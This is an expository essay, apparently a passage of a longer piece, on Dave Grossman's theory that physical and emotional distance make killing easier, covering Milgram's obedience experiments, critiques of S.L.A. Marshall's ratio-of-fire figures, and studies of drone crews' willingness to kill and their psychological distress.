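# Dave Grossman's claim that distance makes killing easier, and its use in debates about drones and autonomous weapons

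## Grossman's argument in On Killing (1995)

Dave Grossman is a former US Army Ranger who taught psychology at West Point. His book *On Killing* (1995) is about what it takes to get people to kill in war and how killing affects them afterward. In its best-known argument, Grossman claims that most people find killing very hard, but that it gets easier as their physical and emotional distance from the victim grows. People have since invoked this idea in debates about armed drones and autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention), because both technologies increase the distance between soldiers and the people killed.

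Armies and police forces widely adopted the book. In his critical essay *Killing for Their Country* (2023), the military historian Robert Engen notes that the FBI Academy made it required reading, that West Point put it on the curriculum, and that it reached the Canadian Forces and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The US Marine Corps added it to its recommended reading list. In a 1998 essay for Christianity Today, *Why are kids shooting their classmates?*, Grossman wrote that he traveled the world training medical, police and military personnel.

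### Three claims

The book makes three claims that readers often treat as one. The resistance claim is that most people have a strong inborn resistance to killing other people. The distance claim is that this resistance weakens as physical or emotional distance from the victim grows. The harm claim is that killing from further away does the killer less psychological harm.

None of the three claims entails the others. Distance could weaken the reluctance to kill even if that reluctance came from upbringing and law and was not inborn. If distance does make people more willing to fire, they might still suffer for it later, and perhaps more of them would, because more of them would have killed someone.

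For the resistance claim, Grossman, in *Defeating the Enemy’s Will*, an essay on maneuver warfare from the early 1990s that covers much of the same ground as the book, starts with animals. Rattlesnakes use their fangs on other species but wrestle each other; piranhas bite anything that moves but fight their own kind with flicks of the tail. An animal facing a rival of its own species can fight, flee, submit, or posture, which means bluffing with size and noise, and it almost never fights to the death. Grossman thinks soldiers behave in much the same way. The main support is the report by S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian, that only 15 to 20 percent of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at an exposed enemy. Grossman adds the muskets that the armies left on the field at Gettysburg, some 12,000 of which held more than one load, and takes them as a sign that men went through the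 motions of loading so as not to shoot. (A frightened man who did not notice a misfire could also have loaded twice.)

### Physical distance

Grossman's scale of physical distance depends less on yards than on what the killer can see and hear.

Bomber and artillery crews are at the far end, where they cannot make out individual victims without an aid such as radar. Grossman calls refusals to fire at this range "extraordinarily rare" and expects these crews to suffer little or no trauma from the killing itself. *Living with Killing* (Venable 2023), a study of American bomber crews that disputes this part of the argument, cites *On Killing* for a further prediction that bomber crews should kill more easily than fighter pilots, who work closer in. Sailors are also near this end. Peace Magazine's review of *On Killing* says they suffer less because most of them never have to kill anyone directly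 and because nobody is trying to kill them in particular. The second reason concerns the sailor's own safety rather than distance from the victim, and the two are hard to separate with almost any long-range weapon.

The next range is middle range, where a soldier can see an enemy and hit him with a rifle but cannot read his face or judge the wound. Doubt helps the soldier at this distance, because when a whole squad is shooting, each member can suppose that somebody else's bullet did it. Grossman interviewed a veteran of the 101st Airborne Division who had fought at Bastogne and who talked freely until the subject of his own kills came up. The veteran said that usually you couldn't be sure who had done it, then began, "But the one time I was sure", and broke off in tears.

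The hand grenade complicates the scale because soldiers throw it from fairly close. Grossman reports that soldiers who would not shoot an enemy at close range were more willing to attack one with a grenade. According to Peace Magazine's summary, using a grenade also disturbs a soldier less than using a rifle, especially when he neither sees the victim nor hears the screams. So an enemy behind a wall can be more distant, in Grossman's sense, than one in the open at the same range.

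At close range, the killer sees a face and has no doubt about who fired. Grossman quotes the novelist William Manchester, who shot a Japanese soldier with a pistol, whispered "I'm sorry" and vomited. Killing with a bayonet or knife is worse still. Grossman says soldiers almost never stab an enemy who is facing them, and cites John Keegan's finding that edged weapons caused only a fraction of one percent of the wounds at the Somme, most of those in the back. Killing with bare hands meets the strongest resistance. Venable summarizes the book as saying that those who kill at close range rarely escape deep emotional scars.

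Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Few men at the Somme died by the bayonet, but shells and machine guns killed many before they came within reach of one. Grossman also points to the terror that Gurkha troops inspired in the Falklands, and to captured Indian mutineers who begged to be shot rather than bayoneted. Those stories are about the dread of being killed at close quarters and do not establish that the man holding the bayonet is reluctant to use it.

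Grossman draws resistance to killing as a curve that is highest at the point of contact and falls as range increases. The essay gives no counts from which anyone could plot this curve, and relies on what Grossman calls "countless incidents" from interviews and research.

### Emotional distance

Emotional distance is whatever makes a victim seem less like a fellow human, and it can vary while physical distance stays the same. The clearest example is hiding the victim's face. Grossman cites Israeli research which found that captors are significantly more likely to kill hostages who are hooded or blindfolded. If the finding holds, it is striking, because a calculating kidnapper has the least reason to kill a hostage who has seen nothing and cannot be a witness. But the hood may not be what makes killing easier, since captors who already expect to kill may be more likely to use one. Grossman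 sees the same process when a firing squad's victim is blindfolded and when an executioner shoots someone in the back of the head.

Battlefield pursuit is the other main example. Grossman, following Clausewitz and the French officer Ardant du Picq, says that most deaths in historical battles came after one side turned and ran. Alexander the Great, who never lost a battle or had to flee, lost fewer than 700 men to the sword in all his years of war, by du Picq's count. Grossman argues that fleeing men were easier to kill because their faces were no longer visible. But they had also stopped fighting back, which made killing them much safer.

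Grossman then divides emotional distance into four kinds:

- Cultural distance comes from racial and ethnic difference, which lets the killer dehumanize the victim.
- Moral distance comes from a belief in one's own moral superiority and in the justice of revenge. Grossman associates it with civil wars.
- Social distance comes from a lifetime's practice, in a stratified society, of thinking of some class of people as less than human.
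- Mechanical distance comes from a screen, a thermal sight, a sniper's scope or some other device between killer and victim.

In his discussion of mechanical distance, Grossman describes the "Nintendo Game" unreality of killing through a television screen. He had in mind the sights and screens of the early 1990s, although the remark now reads like a comment on drones. The United States did not fire missiles from a Predator in combat until 2001.

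Grossman does not resolve whether a device that shows the victim more clearly increases or reduces distance. A sniper's scope adds distance by the definition above, because it puts glass between the shooter and the victim. But it also enlarges the victim's face, which by the argument about hoods and blindfolds should make the shot harder to take.

### What else makes killing easier

Distance is one part of a longer list, and the rest of the list limits what distance alone can explain.

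Armies rely more openly on authority than on any other factor in Grossman's model. Soldiers kill more readily when a leader stands near them, when they respect that leader, when the order to kill is clear and when it seems legitimate. Grossman repeats Marshall's observation that nearly everyone fired while a leader watched and urged them on, and that the rate fell back to 15 to 20 percent once the leader moved away.

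In Grossman's account, members of a group hold each other to the task of killing, which du Picq called "mutual surveillance", and share the guilt, so that no one has to bear sole responsibility for a death. He thinks this is why cannon and machine-gun crews almost always fire effectively while lone riflemen often do not.

The victim matters as well. Borrowing from the Israeli military psychologist Ben Shalit, Grossman supposes that a soldier roughly estimates whether killing a particular person would hurt the enemy, whether the means to do it are available, and whether the soldier would get away with it.

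Grossman also considers the killer's temperament and training. On temperament, he relies on a wartime study by Swank and Marchand that identified about 2 percent of combat soldiers as "aggressive psychopaths" without the normal resistance to killing. On training, he describes how the US Army changed the way it taught shooting after 1945. Recruits in the Second World War lay on a grassy range, fired a series of shots at a bull's-eye and then went to see where they had hit. Later recruits stood in a foxhole in full kit while man-shaped targets popped up in front of them. A hit dropped the target at once, and enough hits earned a badge, praise or a three-day pass. Psychologists call this operant conditioning, which means rewarding a response to a cue until it becomes automatic. Grossman credits it with raising the share of soldiers who fired to 55 percent in Korea and 80 to 95 percent in Vietnam,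 but concedes that the killing rate may not have risen correspondingly, because some of the extra fire may have been posturing.

Grossman combines these factors in a formula, which Venable reproduces. The likelihood of a kill is the product of five terms: the demands of authority, the absolution that a group provides, total distance (physical and emotional together), the attractiveness of the victim as a target, and the killer's predisposition to aggression. Nobody can put numbers on these terms, so the formula is more an illustration than a calculation. But because the terms are multiplied, if any one of them is close to zero, the likelihood of a kill is too, however great the distance. For example, a gunner with no orders to shell a town and no quarrel with anyone in it would not shell it, even from ten miles away.

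In real wars, these factors also occur together. An artillery crew is far from its victims, but its members also work as a group, follow a procedure and take orders from an officer. Such crews rarely refuse to fire, which the claims about distance, authority and the group all predict equally well. Machine-gunners fire reliably from much closer, which suggests that the group may explain much of this willingness to fire.

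### Milgram's experiments

Isolating the effect of distance requires varying it while holding the other factors constant. Stanley Milgram did something close to this at Yale in the early 1960s, and Grossman bases his list of enabling factors partly on the results.

Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory and punishment. Each volunteer read out word pairs to a "learner", in fact an accomplice, and had to give an electric shock for every wrong answer, going up by 15 volts each time to a maximum of 450. The shocks were fake. An experimenter in a lab coat stayed in the room and told anyone who hesitated to go on. Milgram then moved the learner closer in four steps, with 40 new volunteers at each. *Obedience to Authority* (1974) reports how many went to 450 volts.

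| Condition | Contact with the victim | Obeyed to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | In another room, unseen; pounds on the wall at 300 volts | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Voice feedback | In another room; protests come through the wall | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Proximity | In the same room, a few feet away | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Touch-proximity | Volunteer must force the victim's hand onto a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

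This is good evidence for a version of the distance claim, because obedience fell by more than half while the orders and the stated purpose stayed the same. The effect was uneven, though. Hearing the victim protest changed the outcome for one person in forty, and sharing a room with the victim changed it for nine more. Sharing a room brought participants closer to the victim and also let them see him, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Milgram thought part of the effect came from the link between acting and seeing the consequences. *I saw a man*, on the blog Geographical Imaginations, quotes the remark that hurting someone is easier given "a physical separation of the act and its consequences".

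In Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter's distance from the participant affected obedience at least as much as the victim's distance did. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, the share of participants who obeyed fully dropped to roughly a fifth.

The Yale experiment differed greatly from combat. Grossman describes the volunteers as inflicting a "lethal electrical charge", but the experimenter had assured them that the shocks, though painful, would cause no permanent tissue damage. Although many may have believed they were hurting someone badly, few can have intended to kill. The victim was a mild stranger who posed no threat and had not harmed any of their friends. All the distances fit inside one building, so the results don't show whether a pilot at 20,000 feet differs from a rifleman at 200 yards in willingness to kill. They also don't show whether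 the reluctance to kill is inborn, since the volunteers were adults who had had a lifetime to learn not to harm others.

Milgram's experiment is even weaker support for the claim that distance makes killing less distressing. Milgram counted who obeyed, and people could obey while distressed. The passage Grossman quotes from Milgram describes an initially poised businessman who became a stuttering wreck within twenty minutes, close to nervous collapse, but still obeyed to the end.

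### Moral disengagement and moral injury

Two terms from elsewhere in psychology come up constantly alongside Grossman's, and neither means the same thing as distance.

Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards. They use euphemisms for what they are doing, or tell themselves that a worthy cause requires it. They shift responsibility to a superior or spread it across a group, play down the harm, blame the victim or think of the victim as less than human. This overlaps considerably with Grossman's account, since cultural distance is close to dehumanization, and his factors of authority and group resemble shifted responsibility. But Bandura is describing mental processes that can happen at any range. A guard can do all of these things while standing next to a prisoner. Physical distance is part of the situation, and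 it may make some of them easier without guaranteeing any.

Moral injury is lasting distress after having done, allowed or witnessed something that violates one's moral beliefs. Venable, drawing on the US National Center for PTSD, distinguishes it from post-traumatic stress, which is marked more by hyperarousal, with flashbacks, anger and constant alertness. The difference matters for the claim about psychological harm because distance may not affect both conditions in the same way. Distance from the enemy can spare a soldier much of the fear for his own life, but it does much less to protect a bombardier from moral injury if he found the bombs easy to release and later learned where they fell.

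## How historians and other scholars tested the evidence (1947 to the present)

Grossman's figure for how few riflemen fired comes from one short book, S.L.A. Marshall's *Men Against Fire* (1947). Marshall, who had worked for a Detroit newspaper before the Army made him a combat historian, said he based the book on hundreds of group interviews in which the survivors of a rifle company pieced together a fight afterward. John Keegan and other leading military historians repeated Marshall's ratio of fire, the share of soldiers in a unit who fire their weapons in battle. According to Fredric Smoler's 1989 American Heritage article, *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot*, none of them cited any other source for it.

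### What Marshall claimed

Marshall's definition of a non-firer changes within a single chapter. He first warns commanders that no more than a quarter of their men will "ever strike a real blow", and that the rest "will not fire or will not persist in firing". Later he puts the average who fired at 15 percent, counting anyone who used any weapon, from a carbine to a machine gun, at any point in an engagement. This looser test should have produced a higher figure, but even in the best companies only one man in four met it.

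Marshall also had several explanations. He wrote that fear makes the body inert, and that in any office or workshop a minority does most of the work. Grossman took up another of his explanations, which Engen (2011) quotes in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, that the ordinary man has an "inner and usually unrealized resistance" to killing and will avoid it if he can. Marshall mostly attributed this resistance to civilization, which teaches people to fear aggression so thoroughly that it keeps soldiers from firing. The idea that the resistance is inborn comes more from Grossman.

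The higher figures for Korea and Vietnam also come from Marshall, who used the same kind of interview. Grossman's argument depends on both the low early figure, to show that the resistance exists, and the later rise, to show that training can overcome it. In a later book he called the change from 15 percent in Normandy to 90 percent in the Falklands "a six-fold increase in combat effectiveness". In the 2008 essay on Grossman, which the Canadian Army republished in 2023, Engen judges that most of Grossman's other historical evidence is anecdotal or derives from Marshall.

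### The search for Marshall's data

Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Germany in 1944 and 1945, took the ratio of fire as an insult to his men. One of his old sergeants asked, "Did the SOB think we clubbed the Germans to death?" Leinbaugh searched for the source of the number and eventually contacted Roger Spiller, a historian at the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, who was also suspicious of it. Spiller published his findings in December 1988.

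Marshall claimed to have interviewed more companies than he had time for. He put the number at about 400 in the book, 603 in lectures at Leavenworth and "something over 500" in 1957. He also said that reconstructing one day of combat took two to four days. At two days each, 400 companies would have taken 800 days, but Marshall reached Britain in late June 1944, less than eleven months before Germany surrendered. By Spiller's most generous estimate, Marshall would have finished in October or November 1946, around the time he was writing the book.

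Spiller also found no hint in Marshall's letters that he was collecting statistics, and no tallies in his surviving notebooks. John Westover, the assistant who usually sat in on the interviews, did not remember Marshall ever asking who had failed to fire. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

Makin Island, where Marshall developed his method in November 1943, is an awkward case for his theory. The Army's account of the battle, which two colleagues edited and partly rewrote from Marshall's manuscript, describes "trigger-happy" men as a problem. When an engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees, the troops fired into them. Shouted orders failed to stop the shooting, even after the engineer admitted that he had only heard firing. Engen, citing Marshall's memoirs, adds that Marshall saw wild shooting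 on Makin but decided not to report it because he already believed that the infantry's real problem was too little fire. Heavy shooting doesn't establish how many men fired, but Marshall should have weighed this evidence instead of setting it aside.

In *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*, a letter in American Heritage replying to Smoler, Marshall's assistant in Europe agreed that a large share of American soldiers were not aggressive, but conceded that Marshall was wrong to put a number on it. He estimated the true number of interviews at perhaps a hundred, and said Marshall had also read scores of reports from other field historians. He wrote that Marshall of course hadn't asked who fired, because soldiers would answer about as accurately as schoolchildren answer questions about brushing their teeth. But he said that he and Marshall had discussed the ratio since they first met.

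This defends Marshall's impression but gives up his statistics. It also supports Grossman less than it seems to. The assistant remembered men who skulked, who moved only under direct orders, or who would go to the guardhouse or a psychiatric ward rather than face fire. They sound afraid of being killed, and nothing in the description suggests they were unwilling to kill.

### Marshall in Korea

For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed another witness, Frank Brennan, who had watched Marshall work in Korea. In April 1953 Brennan was a lieutenant with the 7th Infantry Division and escorted Marshall to units fresh from combat, including some at Pork Chop Hill. Brennan described Marshall sitting with half a dozen haggard men in a sandbagged bunker, asking open questions for an hour or two about what each had seen and done, and writing a few cryptic notes on a steno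 pad. Brennan found the approach very effective.

The subject of firing came up, but Marshall did not pursue it. Brennan had read *Men Against Fire* in training and asked whether its percentages could be supported. Marshall assured him they could, though Brennan could not recall getting a definite answer about whether anyone had tried to count. Chambers concluded that the famous figure was "probably a guess".

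Brennan was one man recalling two or three outings after nearly half a century. He also met Marshall too late to see where the main figures came from, since the first had appeared in 1947 and Marshall had gathered the Korean one on an earlier visit, in the winter of 1950–51. Brennan's account is good evidence of Marshall's habits, but Chambers has to infer from those habits what Marshall did in Europe.

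The Korean figure may still be sound. Chambers notes that Kelly Jordan, in a 2002 study for the Journal of Military History, accepts it but attributes it to smaller squads and more automatic weapons rather than better training. This is a problem for Grossman, because even Marshall thought that men on machine guns fired reliably. If only the men with automatic weapons ever fired, the ratio would be 17 percent in a squad of twelve with two of them and 50 percent in a squad of eight with four, even though no rifleman had changed his behavior.

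### Canadian and British records

Spiller had shown that Marshall lacked data, but not what soldiers had actually done. To find out, Engen read more than 150 of the several hundred questionnaires, held in archives in Ottawa, that Canadian infantry officers completed in 1944 and 1945. Book and Sword's *Against A Noble Lie* (2021), a review of Engen's resulting book, describes the respondents as captains, majors and lieutenant-colonels who wrote for an internal military audience within a few weeks of leaving combat. They had good reason to be frank, because the Army wanted to use their answers to improve training during the war.

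Engen found no officer who reported that riflemen were failing to fire. A few mentioned soldiers who took no active part in the fighting, but only when discussing combat fatigue or inexperienced replacements. Most officers were satisfied with their men's shooting, and those who complained usually said the men fired too much, wasted ammunition and gave away their positions. Engen argues that an officer would have noticed if three quarters of his riflemen weren't fighting.

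That is plausible, but these officers were all Canadian, and their silence does not show how many soldiers fired. Marshall's account could also explain that silence, because he insisted that even the soldiers did not realize how few of them were firing. An officer behind a hedge can hear heavy fire without knowing how many rifles were firing.

A British team came closer to doing what Marshall said he had done. Between June 1944 and May 1945, the Weapons Technical Staff Field Force and its Canadian wing studied how infantry used their weapons in more than 100 rifle companies in northwest Europe, interviewing private soldiers as well as officers. They reported that the Sten gun was unreliable and that the standard rifle performed well. Engen found no sign in their work that large numbers of men were not using either weapon. He grants that this is not positive evidence, but it is hard to see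 how investigators studying weapon use could have missed such a widespread failure to use them.

American soldiers might have been different, in which case Marshall's finding was much narrower than he thought. A defender writing in American Heritage's *Marshall Continued* insisted that Marshall meant it to apply to Western citizen armies generally. Engen found wartime complaints about men not firing, almost all of them in US Army reports, but some of the American reports that raise the problem also criticize excessive shooting. Samuel Stouffer's large wartime survey of American soldiers also points toward too much fire. Soldiers said that shooting before they could see a target was a far more common mistake among new replacements than freezing or lacking aggression. Engen accepts that Marshall may have found low volumes of fire in some American companies at certain times.

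Grossman defended Marshall in 2009 in "S.L.A. Marshall Revisited?", published in the Canadian Military Journal, where Engen's critique had appeared the year before. By Engen's account, Grossman relied heavily on the many important people who believed Marshall, and objected that academics were attacking an old soldier who could no longer fight back. The first point deserves some weight, because according to a letter in American Heritage's *Marshall Pro and Con* (1989), officers with direct combat experience were quite willing to accept Marshall's premise in 1947, and they were in a position to judge it. But James Gavin, who had commanded the 82nd Airborne Division, told Leinbaugh that "All of our infantry fired their weapons." Generals are not neutral about the courage of their own troops, and neither Gavin nor the officers who believed Marshall had counted how many soldiers fired.

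### What a low ratio of fire would mean

Engen's second argument is that even if Marshall was right that only 15 percent of riflemen fired, this would not show that the others were resisting killing. Soldiers also hold their fire because they are frightened or exhausted, they cannot see anyone, shooting would draw return fire, or someone has told them to wait.

Canadian instructors worked hard to teach men to hold their fire. A training memorandum of May 1944 told soldiers to "wait and again wait" even when they were frantic with excitement, and a manual from the same year stressed accuracy over volume of fire. In the hedgerows of Normandy, where men could seldom see far, a rifleman who fired early revealed his position to the enemy. Engen suggests that a falling rate of fire could be a sign of experience and good training, which is nearly the opposite of Marshall's conclusion.

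Some American soldiers thought much the same. In a letter to American Heritage, printed under the same heading as one from Marshall's assistant, a former armored-infantry officer objected that riflemen fire on orders, and that a man without orders "is usually right in doing nothing" because he might hit his own comrades. In War Room's *SLAM FEST*, a discussion from the US Army War College, one speaker points out that it can be stupid to fire a rifle when artillery, aircraft, tanks and mortars can do the work.

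Many riflemen in a battle also have nothing to shoot at. Leinbaugh noted that a division attacking by the book kept one of its three regiments in reserve, and that each attacking regiment, battalion and company also held back a third of its units. That left 16 of the division's 81 rifle platoons in the assault, or about 20 percent. This probably matches Marshall's figure only by coincidence, since Marshall said he was interviewing companies that had fought, but a ratio of fire means little unless we know who was in a position to fire.

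Marshall's theory also goes further than his interviews, because he questioned each company about only one action and could not know whether the same men held their fire every time. Suppose that 15 percent of a company fires in each battle. If it is always the same 15 percent, then 85 percent never fire at all, and a large majority may be unable to bring themselves to kill. But if chance decides who fires each time, only about 20 percent will have gone through ten battles without firing, which rules out such a majority.

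Marshall did make one observation that fear explains poorly. Some of the men who didn't fire, he wrote, "did not shirk the final risk of battle". A man who advances under fire without shooting is not simply hiding, and if this happened often, it would be the best evidence in the book for the resistance claim. But the observation depends on Marshall's word, and the men may have held their fire for tactical reasons. Canadian units, for instance, were advised to keep an attack moving by holding their fire and bypassing pockets of the enemy.

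### Animals, obedience and the 2 percent

Grossman could defend the resistance claim on biological grounds without relying on Marshall at all. Engen, who admits that he is no biologist, replies that many animals kill their own kind. Between 1974 and 1977, Jane Goodall watched one band of chimpanzees exterminate another. Wolves and lions also kill members of their own species, and pavement ants fight pitched battles. Natural selection favors traits that help individuals and their close kin to reproduce, whether or not those traits are good for the species. Restraint can evolve where a serious fight would badly injure the winner too, but there is no reason to expect it everywhere.

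This refutes the general rule that Grossman drew from rattlesnakes and piranhas, but people could still have evolved a resistance that chimpanzees lack, as Engen allows. Engen also cites American crime figures, in which more than half of the homicides with a known motive in 1995 and 1996 grew out of trivial quarrels. This evidence is weaker because it covers only people who killed, and most people never do, as Grossman would predict.

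Engen also uses Milgram's obedience experiments against Grossman. If an experimenter could so easily get ordinary people to give what they believed were terrible shocks, he argues, the resistance to killing probably does not exist. This goes too far, because people can override a real aversion when someone in authority insists. He is more convincing when he objects that Grossman's exceptions for groups, orders and fleeing enemies cover so much of warfare that the resistance claim rules out very little.

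Grossman's claim that 2 percent of soldiers are natural killers rests on particularly thin evidence. The 2 percent were the soldiers still holding up after 60 days of sustained combat, by which time the other 98 percent had become psychiatric casualties. Grossman infers that such men did most of history's face-to-face killing. But knowing who broke down doesn't identify who killed, because a soldier could kill in his first week and collapse in his eighth.

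Engen counters that support troops behind the lines are reportedly more likely than combat soldiers to plunder, abuse civilians and kill prisoners. Ben Shalit found that Israeli support troops broke the military code many times more often than combat troops did, although those violations include much besides killing. If only rare natural killers did such things, they would have to be oddly concentrated among support troops. Grossman's own idea of emotional distance offers a better explanation, because support troops also reportedly hate the enemy more than combat troops do.

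### Close fighting as a social problem

A scholar can accept much of Grossman's picture of combat without accepting the biology. In *Why Humans Fight*, a sociological study of close-range violence, Malešević agrees that face-to-face fighting is "remarkably rare" and cites Grossman among the authorities for this. More than 95 percent of British military casualties in the Second World War, for example, came from weapons used at a distance. But the rarity of close fighting is poor evidence that soldiers are reluctant to do it. An army with artillery seldom needs to get close. When Hannibal ambushed a Roman army at the Trebia in 218 BCE, most of the dead fell while retreating, but the ambush was also good tactics.

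Malešević argues that willingness to fight depends on the organizations that send people to fight, the beliefs that justify it and the emotional bonds within small groups, so the same man may fight in one setting and avoid it in another. In his view, this willingness is not fixed in a person or in the species, so there is no single answer to how strongly human beings resist killing.

The sociologist Randall Collins, whose work Malešević draws on, attributes the difficulty of violence to "confrontational tension", the strain people feel when they face each other in open hostility. Collins thinks violence mostly happens when someone finds a way around this strain, for instance by picking a weak victim or attacking from far away. If he is right, the distance claim could be true even if the resistance claim is false.

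Engen reaches a similar position, although he rejects the resistance claim. He thinks any reluctance people have about killing comes from ethics and upbringing, but he calls Grossman's work on the relevance of physical distance "extremely insightful". This praise does not test the distance claim. Marshall's figures could not be used to test it either, because they do not separate soldiers who were close to the enemy from those who were far away.

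## Drones and the people who fly them (2001 to 2026)

An American drone crew has a pilot, who flies the aircraft and releases its missiles, and a sensor operator, who aims the camera and holds a laser on the target until the missile lands. They often sit in Nevada while the aircraft circles over another continent. Scott Swanson carried out the first such strike, in Afghanistan in October 2001. Thirteen years later he wrote that the sight of a body thrown through the air was still "burned into my memory", and that the strike had felt "nothing like a video game". In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, Enemark quotes this account in reply to a popular argument that drones make killing too easy.

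### The "PlayStation mentality" argument

Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2010 of "a playstation mentality to killing". The warning was a small part of his case, which was mostly legal. The official summary of his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010) is about the laws that targeted killing had blurred. According to Reuters' *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010), he wanted the CIA to stop its strikes and leave any justified ones to regular armed forces with proper oversight.

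The reasoning has four steps. Crews are thousands of miles from the people they attack and in no danger from them. They see these people only on a screen. Distance, whether physical or created by the screen, weakens the resistance to killing. Crews will therefore kill too readily, by firing too often or with too little care.

The third step is Grossman's distance claim, an intuition much older than his book. Clausewitz thought that a man might feel some anger as he used a sling, less when he fired a musket, and even less with a cannon. Other critics put the point more harshly than Alston. In 2010 Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est wrote of "cubicle warriors" who attack blips on a screen without being fully aware that the blips are people. Laurie Calhoun worried about training crews to kill "in the manner of sociopaths". In *Distance in War* (2015), Campo objects that such claims rested mostly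 on supposition, because there was little research on how crews responded to killing.

Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer who had flown both F-16s and drones, interviewed 111 crew members from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed. They played video games for an average of 2.4 hours a week, about as much as other adults, and all of them rejected the comparison of their work to a game. But people naturally reject a comparison that insults them, so their answers are little evidence of how readily they kill. Grossman's own model gives the critics better support because, as Campo points out, the curve in *On Killing* already shows bomber crews with almost no resistance to killing, and drone crews would be placed at an even greater distance.

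If screens make people kill too readily, the problem extends to most modern air forces, not just to drone crews. Mary Cummings, a former F-18 pilot, told LiveScience that, like drone pilots, she saw everything through cameras and television screens, and that there is little difference between being 5,000 miles away and five miles up.

The final step holds only if the crew's reluctance limits killing, but crews do not choose most of their targets. Motherboard's *Don't Blame the Military Drone Pilots* describes a strike in Afghanistan in which children came into view and the pilot in Nevada wanted to hold fire. The controller on the ground acknowledged the children, then said, "when I tell you to shoot, you're gonna shoot." The pilot was more reluctant than the controller despite being farther away, although the soldiers on the ground may have felt a danger that the pilot did not. The Intercept's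 *The Psychological Tolls and Moral Hazards of Drone Warfare* cites an investigation of a 2019 campaign in Helmand, where commanders who wanted to raise their kill counts authorized strikes on unarmed people suspected of having walkie-talkies. Drones could lead to too much killing in this way even if every crew member hated killing.

### An experiment with ladybugs

Because researchers can't ethically have volunteers kill people, the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues tested the distance claim in 2017 with ladybugs, which people tend to find lucky or cute and might hesitate to kill. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the experiment. An assistant showed 317 university students a conveyor-belt machine that appeared to grind up any ladybug that dropped into it. The machine was fake, and no ladybugs died. Each student then received ten ladybugs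 in clear plastic capsules and was told to kill at least two, but could kill all ten.

Some students sat two feet from the machine. The others worked from a different room, where they saw and heard it over a video link. Half of the remote group believed the machine was in the same building, and half believed it was in a laboratory across the country. The remote students killed more ladybugs than the students in the room with the machine. Among the remote students, believing the machine was across the country did not significantly increase the number killed.

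This supports the distance claim, but suggests that being out of the room matters more than how many miles away someone is. Obedience in Milgram's experiments likewise dropped sharply once the victim was in the same room. If the same is true of killing people, a drone crew in Nevada might be no more willing to fire than Cummings was in her F-18, since neither is anywhere near the victim. The live picture and sound also did not cancel the effect of being elsewhere.

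Ladybugs are a poor substitute for people, and few students can have thought that killing one was gravely wrong. The instructions also required everyone to kill at least two, so the experiment measured how far people went once they had started. It could not show whether someone who would otherwise have refused to kill would do so at a distance.

In related work at the same university, Choi, Mcmanus and colleagues (2017) surveyed people several weeks after an insect-killing task. Participants remembered killing fewer insects than they had, and being more troubled than they had been. If soldiers' memories change in the same way, interviews long after a strike may exaggerate how distressing it was at the time.

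### What drone crews see

Drone crews sometimes watch a person for weeks before they kill him, whereas the students in the ladybug experiment had no earlier contact with the insects. This long observation is the main reason to doubt that crews have the kind of distance the "PlayStation" argument depends on.

Peter Lee, an ethicist and former Royal Air Force chaplain, studied the two British squadrons that fly the Reaper, a larger successor to the Predator. Between 2016 and 2018 he conducted 90 interviews. Of these, 45 were with serving crew members, 21 with former ones and 24 with spouses and partners (Brookman-Byrne, 2020, *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies*). Lee, who describes himself as a cautious advocate of armed drones, finds Grossman's account compelling for earlier weapons. He thinks physical and psychological distance grew together from the sword to the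 long-range missile.

Lee argues in *The Distance Paradox* that the Reaper broke this link. At full magnification, its camera gives a view much like a First World War pilot's view of an enemy aircraft about a hundred yards away. One Reaper pilot, who had flown fast jets for years, described learning when a man ate, when he drove to the mosque and how he played with his children. After a strike, the Reaper stays overhead while the family receives the body, which a jet pilot usually cannot stay long enough to see. Grossman had written that bomber crews in the Second World War could deny to themselves that they were trying to kill any specific individual. Reaper crews often can't, because much of their work is making sure they have the right person.

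Lee's interviews and observations also contradict the idea that crews are bored or detached. He sat behind a sensor operator who held his breath for the half minute a missile was in the air, then said, "My heart's beating out of my chest!" Only a handful of the people he interviewed claimed that the work did not affect them, and when two of them said so, their spouses laughed. But responses varied widely. One very experienced crew member described being "absolutely cold" during a strike, with a heart rate that barely moved, and another said he missed the thrill.

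Drone crews were also distressed by violence they could only watch. Eighteen hours after returning from a school trip where he had helped children canoe and abseil, a sensor operator called Simmo watched a prisoner being beheaded and could do nothing to stop it. His distress is evidence that a screen can convey horror, but it has less bearing on the harm claim, which is about what killing does to the killer.

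### How much distress

Medical studies of American crews have found less trauma than these stories might suggest. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared all 709 Air Force drone pilots and all 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft who served between 2003 and 2011 (Psychiatric News, *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft*, 2013). About 8 percent of the drone pilots and 6 percent of the others had a mental health problem on record, and after adjustment the two groups had similar rates. Otto had expected the drone pilots to do worse. Kelly's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots* quotes her as saying that they "witness the carnage", whereas other pilots leave as soon as possible.

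Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 drone operators and found that 4.3 percent had at least moderate symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Enemark compares this with 10 to 18 percent among troops returning from deployment. The gap may not support the harm claim, because many of those troops had been in danger themselves, and fear for one's own life is a major cause of post-traumatic stress. The operators' distance from the enemy's weapons could explain the difference even if distance from the victim had no effect. The Air Force's researchers also found in 2011 that 14 to 26 percent of crew members were emotionally exhausted, mostly because of shift work and long hours.

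Surveys of post-traumatic stress may miss moral injury. Brandon Bryant, a sensor operator from 2007 to 2011, said his own trouble was "more moral injury" and he had "paid a spiritual and mental price" without physical harm.

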